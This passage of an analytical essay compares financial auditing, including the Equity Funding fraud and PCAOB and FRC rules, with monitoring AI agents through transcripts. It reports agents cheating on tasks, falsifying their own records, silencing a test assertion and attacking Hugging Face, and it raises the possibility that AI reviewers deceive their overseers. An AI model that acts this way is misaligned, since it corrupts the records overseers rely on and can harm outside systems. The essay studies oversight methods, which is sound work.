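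Mohl and colleagues calculated how many transcripts people would need to read for different purposes. If people recognise 80 percent of the instances of a flaw, finding none in about 75 transcripts is enough to rule out that the flaw affects 5 percent or more of them. Reading about 200 is enough to estimate how common a flaw is to within five percentage points, as long as it affects fewer than one transcript in ten. Measuring a scanner's detection rate requires about 100 confirmed cases of the flaw. To find that many, people have to read about 1,000 transcripts if one in ten has the flaw, and about 10,000 if one in a hundred does. Mohl and colleagues tried to reduce the reading by choosing many transcripts that the scanners had flagged, but still had trouble reaching 100 cases.

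These calculations help explain why Hall and Thompson found AI auditors useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is but not for catching nearly every case. Estimating a rate requires knowing how often the assistant is wrong, which a limited number of unaided labels can establish, but catching every case requires knowing which transcripts it got wrong. Knowing that 20 bad transcripts remain among 94,070 does not help anyone find them. If a single undetected case could do serious harm, a 98 percent detection rate is not enough, however good the labels are.

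### Old labels and new systems

All these calculations assume the assistant makes mistakes as often on the new transcripts as on the labelled ones. MALT's transcripts come from 21 models available by October 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

Misbehaviour may become rarer, which would make an assistant's flags less likely to be correct. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If the share of bad transcripts in the example fell from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the assistant would flag 98 bad transcripts and 4,995 innocent ones, so only about one flag in 52 would be correct.

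Misbehaviour may also become harder to recognise. Suppose a new model cheats in 1 percent of transcripts, as the old one did, but more subtly, so that the assistant now catches only 60 percent of the cheating. The assistant flags 5.55 percent of the transcripts. An overseer who puts the old detection rate of 98 percent into the formula will estimate that 0.6 percent are bad and report that cheating has fallen by about 40 percent. With only the old labels, the overseer cannot tell whether the new model cheats less or cheats more subtly. This is a realistic concern, since the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

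Search researchers have a similar problem. Soboroff points out that a new engine can lose points on an old answer key for finding documents that older engines missed. Dietz and colleagues add that testing an AI judge on past engines can show only that it recognises the best engines of that time, although researchers want to use the judge to identify the best future ones.

A change in the assistant's set-up can also look like a change in the system under review. Slater and colleagues studied AI auditors that invent situations to see whether another model will misbehave. When they gave the auditor a description of a related test and transcripts from it, the average score for reward hacking rose in all four pairs of models they tried, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a scale of 1 to 10. The description alone produced much of the increase. An overseer who improves the auditor's instructions between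 testing one model and the next may therefore conclude that the second model behaves worse.

Dietz and colleagues recommend regularly collecting human labels on new questions and having a trusted organisation keep some of them secret, so that nobody can train a model on the answers. METR published only 7,179 of its transcripts, partly for this reason. But old transcripts can differ from a new model's work even if they are kept secret, so people also have to label some of the new model's transcripts.

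The work this takes depends mostly on transcript length. One person would need nine working weeks to label 300 flagged transcripts and 60 cleared ones at an hour each, but about eight years at 46 hours each, the estimated average for the transcripts at OpenAI. For records that long, overseers can realistically label only short passages without AI, and those labels can't be used to measure how often the assistant misses something that makes sense only in context.

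## How accountants came to audit with computers, and how far the comparison holds

Accountants have used software for about half a century to check records too long for people to read. Overseers of AI could cite this practice as proof that a checker can depend on machines and stay independent. How far that is true depends on what the software did and what accountants kept doing without it.

A financial auditor is an independent accountant who checks a company's financial statements for material errors, meaning errors large enough to influence people who rely on the statements. Auditors started using computers because their clients were already using them.

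### Around the computer, then through it

General Electric is thought to have been the first company to do its accounts on a computer, in 1954. For about ten years afterwards, most auditors worked "around" the computer, checking its results without examining the program or the stored data. To check a lender's interest, for example, an auditor picked some loans, worked out the interest by hand from the paper agreements, and compared it with the printout.

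This method was reasonable as long as the computer printed everything an auditor needed. But people can check only a small part of a large file by hand, and the method assumes that the printout, which the client makes, matches what is in the computer.

Auditors then began to work "through" the computer, using software to test the client's programs and data. *Fifty years of IT auditing*, a history in the Dutch journal Compact, reports that large accounting firms employed programmers for this. The programmers carried their programs on punch cards in suitcases and usually ran them on the client's own machine, so they had to make sure nobody tampered with the programs or the data. One large firm had as many as thirty people who only wrote programs for annual audits. In the 1980s, personal computers and standard packages such as ACL and IDEA made most of these programmers unnecessary.

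In the same decade, Canada's institute of accountants often showed a presentation that imagined an auditor in the year 2000 connecting his computer to the client's and letting the program do the rest. Instead, in the 1990s many auditors turned from analysing data to testing the systems that produced it. Data analysis has since revived, but it flags many unusual transactions, and auditors spend a lot of money finding out what caused them.

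### What Equity Funding exposed

Equity Funding Corporation of America sold life insurance together with shares in mutual funds. A customer might buy $1,000 of shares, pledge them for a $400 loan from the company, and use the loan to pay the insurance premium. From about 1964 the company recorded income and loans that did not exist, and from 1969 it also recorded fictitious insurance policies. It sold most of these policies to other insurers, which paid cash up front and expected to receive the premiums in later years. No customers were paying those premiums, so the company had to invent more policies every year to raise the money.

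Equity Funding collapsed in April 1973, and investors lost $300 million, according to Fortune's *Those daring young con men of Equity Funding* (2025). The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) appointed a committee to find out whether auditing standards had to change. AICPA's *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975) found that $2.1 billion of the $3.2 billion in life insurance on the company's books at the end of 1972 was fictitious.

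The total for customers' loans was also false, with 61 percent of it made up. When the auditors needed a list of individual loans, employees had the computer print the genuine ones repeatedly until the list added up to the false total. Genuine loans must have been listed about two and a half times each, on average. To hide the repeats, the employees left out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number. An auditor who picked a line and asked for the paperwork would usually receive a real loan agreement.

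The company also interfered with confirmations, which are letters asking an outsider to verify a figure. When the auditors wanted a bank to confirm that it held $24 million in bonds, the company addressed the request to an office it had rented under a name similar to the bank's. One of the company's officers apparently signed the reply.

Much of the press called this a computer fraud. The AICPA committee preferred "computer-assisted fraud", because people entered the main false figures by hand and used the computer to produce supporting records. Grosman (1976), who led the audit of the company after its collapse, agrees. He writes in *How to audit a known fraud* that until at least 1969 the fraud required one false entry a month or a quarter and no computer.

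The committee concluded that auditors had not needed computer skills to detect the fraud. They could have prepared the list of loans themselves or controlled its preparation, included names and full account numbers, compared the total with the ledger, and written to borrowers. The committee had some stake in this conclusion because it was judging its own profession's standards, and it did not examine what Equity Funding's auditors had done. But Grosman's figures support the conclusion. In April 1973 the ledger showed about $108 million in loans, while the computer's file of individual loans added up to only $43 million, so anyone who had totalled the file would have found the gap.

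Nobody did, and the fraud came out because people reported their suspicions. Garrett (1973), then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), testified that a Wall Street Journal reporter had told SEC staff what two former employees and the analyst Raymond Dirks suspected.

The Equity Funding case is therefore evidence that auditors should not let the client prepare the material they are checking, and only weak evidence that they need more powerful tools. An overseer who relies on a developer's own summary of its transcripts takes a similar risk.

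After the collapse, Grosman's team took control of the company's computer files, because they did not know which employees to trust. They then used audit software to write to every supposed policyholder and ask whether the policy was real, which would have been very slow by hand. The job took about a month to plan and two or three months to follow up, with about eight people. To Grosman's surprise, many people with valid policies did not answer.

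### Three techniques

Auditors who work through the computer can test the client's program, search the client's data, or recalculate the client's results.

Test data are invented transactions that an auditor uses to check a client's program. The auditor decides what should happen to each one, runs them through the program, and compares the results with what was expected. For a lender, they might include an ordinary loan, a loan at 60 percent interest instead of 6, and a payment to an account that does not exist. The program should calculate interest on the ordinary loan and reject the other two. If it does, the auditor knows that it handles these cases correctly, but not how it handles cases that nobody thought to include. The auditor also has to check that this is the program the client uses every day, and remove the invented transactions from the books afterwards.

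Test data would probably not have exposed the Equity Funding fraud, because a program can process false entries correctly. In AI oversight, the closest equivalent to test data is staged misbehaviour such as METR's.

Audit software works on a copy of the client's data. The auditor first adds up the file and compares the total with the ledger to check that the file is complete. The software can then list duplicate loan numbers, loans without a borrower's name, and balances above a set limit. It can also draw a random sample of loans and print letters to the borrowers. At Equity Funding, adding up the real loan file would have exposed the fraud. If the company had supplied a false file with invented names and numbers, the total would have matched and the search for duplicates would have found nothing.

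In parallel simulation, the auditor writes a program that does the same job as the client's, runs it on the client's data, and compares the two sets of results.

### Interest on 40,000 loans

Suppose a lender has 40,000 loans of $10,000 each, all at 6 percent and all outstanding for the whole year. The auditor's programmer reads the loan agreements and writes a program that goes through the client's file and does the following for each loan:

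- It reads the balance, the agreed rate and the number of days.
- It calculates the interest as balance × rate × days ÷ 365. Here, that is $10,000 × 0.06 × 365 ÷ 365, or $600.
- It subtracts this figure from the interest in the client's records.
- It lists the loan if the difference is more than $1.

The interest should come to $24 million, but the client's total is $24.06 million. An auditor who compared only the totals might ignore a 0.25% difference. But the program lists 200 loans on which the client recorded $900 instead of $600.

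A person would need more than 3,300 hours to do all these calculations by hand, at five minutes a loan. If the auditor checked a random sample of 60 loans instead, the sample would miss all 200 about 74 percent of the time (0.995 to the 60th power).

Someone has to read some of the agreements to find the reason for the difference. The client's program may have used 9 percent by mistake, or the agreements may allow a higher rate for borrowers who pay late, in which case the auditor's program is wrong.

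Parallel simulation also can't catch a mistake in the client's formula if the auditor's programmer copies that formula instead of working from the agreements. Even independently written programs read the same balances. If 5,000 of the 40,000 borrowers did not exist, both programs would calculate the same $3 million of interest that nobody owed. The auditor could discover this only by looking outside the file, for example by writing to the borrowers.

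### The American rules

American auditors now sometimes analyse every transaction in an account instead of a sample. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of public companies, amended its standards in 2024 to address this practice. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) gives the PCAOB's explanation of the changes. They cover "technology-assisted analysis", meaning the analysis of electronic information with software, but they do not deal specifically with AI or require auditors to use such software. They apply to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so many companies' 2026 accounts are the first affected.

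One amendment concerns how auditors handle the items that software flags. A program that compares the invoice date with the shipping date for every sale may find hundreds of mismatches. The auditor must investigate whether these, alone or together, indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls. The auditor can sometimes investigate items with a common cause as a group, as with the 200 loans above. An auditor who has selected particular items for testing must also consider whether the remaining ones could contain a material misstatement. An overseer of an AI system who followed the same rule would consider whether the transcripts that an AI assistant had cleared could still contain serious problems.

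Even testing every transaction may not provide enough evidence. The PCAOB gives the example of a program that compares the quantities a company invoiced with the quantities it shipped. Both figures come from the company, so the auditor may also need to look at customers' orders and payments.

Another amendment, paragraph .10A, covers electronic information, such as a bank statement, that a company has received from someone else and passes on to the auditor. The auditor must find out where the information came from and what the company did with it, and then test either whether the company changed it or the company's controls over it. For example, the auditor can compare an order in the company's system with the one the customer sent.

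The profession found this duty hard to interpret. In July 2025 the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, wrote to the regulator that discussions with the regulator's staff were not enough and that the paragraph needed clarification (CAQ, 2025). Two months later, PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) allowed auditors to skip the separate test if they conclude, from the risks and from what they have learned about the source and the company's process, that there is no more than a "remote possibility" of changes that make the information unreliable. The PCAOB announced staff examples on October 1 (PCAOB, 2025). The exception saves work when the risk is low, but an auditor who wrongly judges the risk to be remote can skip the test that might have revealed the mistake.

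An overseer has the same problem with transcripts that come from a developer. Transcripts are more like a company's own records than like a bank statement, but auditors have to evaluate company records too. At OpenAI, agents had falsified parts of their own records before the investigators saw them. An assistant that reads a falsified transcript accurately will still give a false account of what happened.

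### How British firms certify their tools

Audit firms also need to know whether their own software works. The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the UK's Financial Reporting Council describes how the six largest firms certify automated tools, which means checking that a tool is reliable and suitable before staff use it in audits. The firms supplied the information in 2024.

All six firms tested their tools, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected output or by reviewing its code. Only two stated a tool's limitations in the certification documents, while others relied on training and guidance to explain them. Most firms recertified a tool only after a change, and they generally relied on the person in charge of the tool to notice when this was needed. One firm required recertification at least every three years.

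The firms acknowledged that their processes might not address the additional risks of AI, and they were planning changes. Some already used machine learning to find unusual transactions, but they used generative AI only to assist staff, for example through chatbots, not to assess risks or obtain audit evidence.

The FRC also found that none of the six firms formally measured how their tools affected audit quality, though the firms could show that a tool worked as designed. This weakens any argument that overseers should trust AI assistants because software has worked for accountants. Overseers can at least use METR's labelled transcripts to estimate how much misbehaviour a monitor misses.

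In the United States, a new standard on audit firms' quality control, QC 1000, also covers technological resources. *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000* (Hagy, 2026) gives its effective date as December 15, 2026.

### The British guidance on generative AI

On March 30, 2026, the FRC published what it describes in FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) as the first guidance by any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI. The document itself, FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), divides the risks to an audit into three categories:

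- The output is deficient. A model may invent or omit information, distort it, reason badly or contradict itself.
- People misuse a good output. An auditor might take a tool's summary of the leases in some contracts for a summary of everything important in them.
- The firm's method is inadequate. A tool may work as intended and staff may use it correctly, but the evidence it provides is weaker than the firm assumes.

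To guard against deficient output, the FRC recommends that firms design the system carefully, test and certify it, train staff and set rules for its use, and have people review its work. More of one safeguard can justify less of another, so a tool that does consistently well in tests may need less review. The FRC also accepts a higher risk of AI mistakes if the audit as a whole is still less likely to miss a material error than with other methods.

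In the first of two contrasting invented examples, a language model summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings and points out what might matter for the audit. The auditor still has to read the minutes. The firm considered dropping this requirement, but was not confident that current models would be consistently good enough. The model therefore helps the auditor decide where to concentrate and may point out something the auditor would have missed.

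In the other example, a model searches all of a company's contracts for signs that the company may have recorded revenue incorrectly. Ordinary software combines these signs into a risk score for each contract, and auditors test the contracts that score above a threshold. The model can refer uncertain cases to a person, but nobody reviews its work contract by contract. The audit firm relies mostly on the tests it ran before releasing the tool, and on auditors noticing signs of problems in the contracts that scored low.

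That last safeguard seems weak, because auditors who examine only high-scoring contracts will see few signs of what the model missed in the others. The example does not require them to read a random sample of the rest, although other parts of the audit may cover some of the same revenue.

The FRC still holds auditors responsible, stating that "the human auditor is always accountable". The chair of the PCAOB, Jim Logothetis, thinks that AI can do only part of an auditor's job, according to *PCAOB's Logothetis* (Hood, 2026). But responsibility alone does not give auditors the means to check a model's work, a problem that Gaube and colleagues warn about for oversight in general.

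### Volume, and what counts as a serious miss

The most obvious similarity between auditing and AI oversight is the volume of records. After companies moved their records onto computers, auditors who wanted to examine more than a sample had to use computers too. AI agents likewise produce more transcripts than people can read.

But an audit is supposed to give reasonable assurance that there are no material errors, so auditors can tolerate small ones. In the interest example, a program that found 195 of the 200 wrong loans would leave an error of $1,500 in a total of $24 million. Accounting therefore offers some reassurance about estimating how often agents cheat, but little about catching every serious case, because ordinary audits do not try to find every error.

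### Four properties of audit software

The auditor controls classic audit software. It runs on the auditor's machine, or on the client's under the auditor's supervision, and a programmer can read every line of it. An overseer can get some of this control over an AI assistant by downloading the model and running it locally, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. Nobody can then change the model without the overseer's knowledge. If a supplier hosts the model, the overseer depends on the supplier to keep the version fixed. The FRC advises audit firms to monitor and control version updates.

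However, an auditor can run a model without understanding it. The FRC notes that audit firms usually cannot obtain a model's training data, and nobody can read a model's weights as a programmer reads code. The FRC responds by putting more emphasis on testing the outputs. That is sensible, but the overseer learns only how the model behaved in the tests, not what rules it follows.

Classic software also gives the same result every time it runs on the same data. The FRC describes language models as "inherently probabilistic", so they may give different results. An overseer can reduce the variation by fixing the model version, instructions and settings, and can save every output for others to examine. These steps make findings easier to trace, but a consistent answer can still be wrong.

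For some tasks, the overseer can avoid the problem by asking the assistant for an ordinary program instead of a verdict. The program might list every transcript in which an agent edited an assertion or changed a test. A person can read the program and try it on known cases, and it will produce the same list every time it runs. The assistant has written classic audit software. The program cannot decide whether o4-mini had a good reason to silence the assertion, though, so a person or a model still has to make that judgement.

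An interest calculator also has no stake in the result. The people who write or run it might, which is why the early programmers guarded their punch cards. An AI assistant may have a stake of its own, yet the FRC's categories of deficient output do not include deliberate deception. That omission is understandable in an ordinary audit, where the model has no obvious reason to favour the client, but it is more serious if an overseer applies the same guidance to a model that reviews its own copies. The overseer can choose a trusted model and verify its evidence, but no test can rule out a motive as securely as reading the code of an interest calculator can.

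Finally, a well-made audit program is built differently from the system it checks. In the interest example, the programmer worked from the loan agreements, so a mistake in the client's program would not carry over. An AI assistant, by contrast, may share errors with the system it reviews. The FRC suggests having one model review another's work, because different models may have different capabilities and biases. Judging by the experiments on shared errors, this often helps only slightly. A check that uses no language model avoids the problem. Auditors will need such checks too if their clients start using language models to keep their books.

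### Evidence from outside the records

Some of the most important audit procedures gather evidence from outside the client's records. Before 1939, American auditors generally did not watch companies count their stock, and they could accept a written statement of what was in the warehouse. Then the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have reported about $10 million of stock that did not exist and overstated what customers owed it by more than $8 million. The profession responded by requiring auditors to observe stock counts and write to customers to confirm their debts.

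Software can choose which warehouse an auditor visits or print the letters sent to customers, but the evidence comes from seeing the goods or hearing from the customer. Auditors also inspect share certificates and other securities, or ask for confirmation from whoever holds them on the company's behalf.

These procedures can fail too. An outside source is useful only if the company being audited does not control it, and Equity Funding's employees had friends answer letters in place of borrowers. Grosman's team got no reply from many genuine policyholders. The AICPA committee points out that an auditor has to stop somewhere, since there is always one more step to take, such as verifying the signature on a confirmation and then the authority of the person who signed it.

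Overseers of AI have some similar sources. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an investigator could compare the agents' transcripts with Hugging Face's own records of the attack. An overseer can check o4-mini's edit by running the edited program and seeing whether the duplicates are still there. Neither check requires trusting an AI assistant's reading of the transcript.

Outside records can also show whether something is missing. *Fifty years of IT auditing* argues that analysing a company's data cannot fully establish whether the data includes every transaction, so auditors also have to examine how the company records them. An auditor can also start from a separate record, such as the delivery notes in a warehouse, and check whether each note appears in the sales ledger. METR's investigators did much the same when they used the agents' message board to test whether their set of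 transcripts was complete.

An auditor can check a $10,000 loan by writing to the borrower, who knows whether she owes the money. But overseers of AI systems also face some questions whose answers no outsider can confirm, such as why an agent silenced an assertion or what a model would do after its release.
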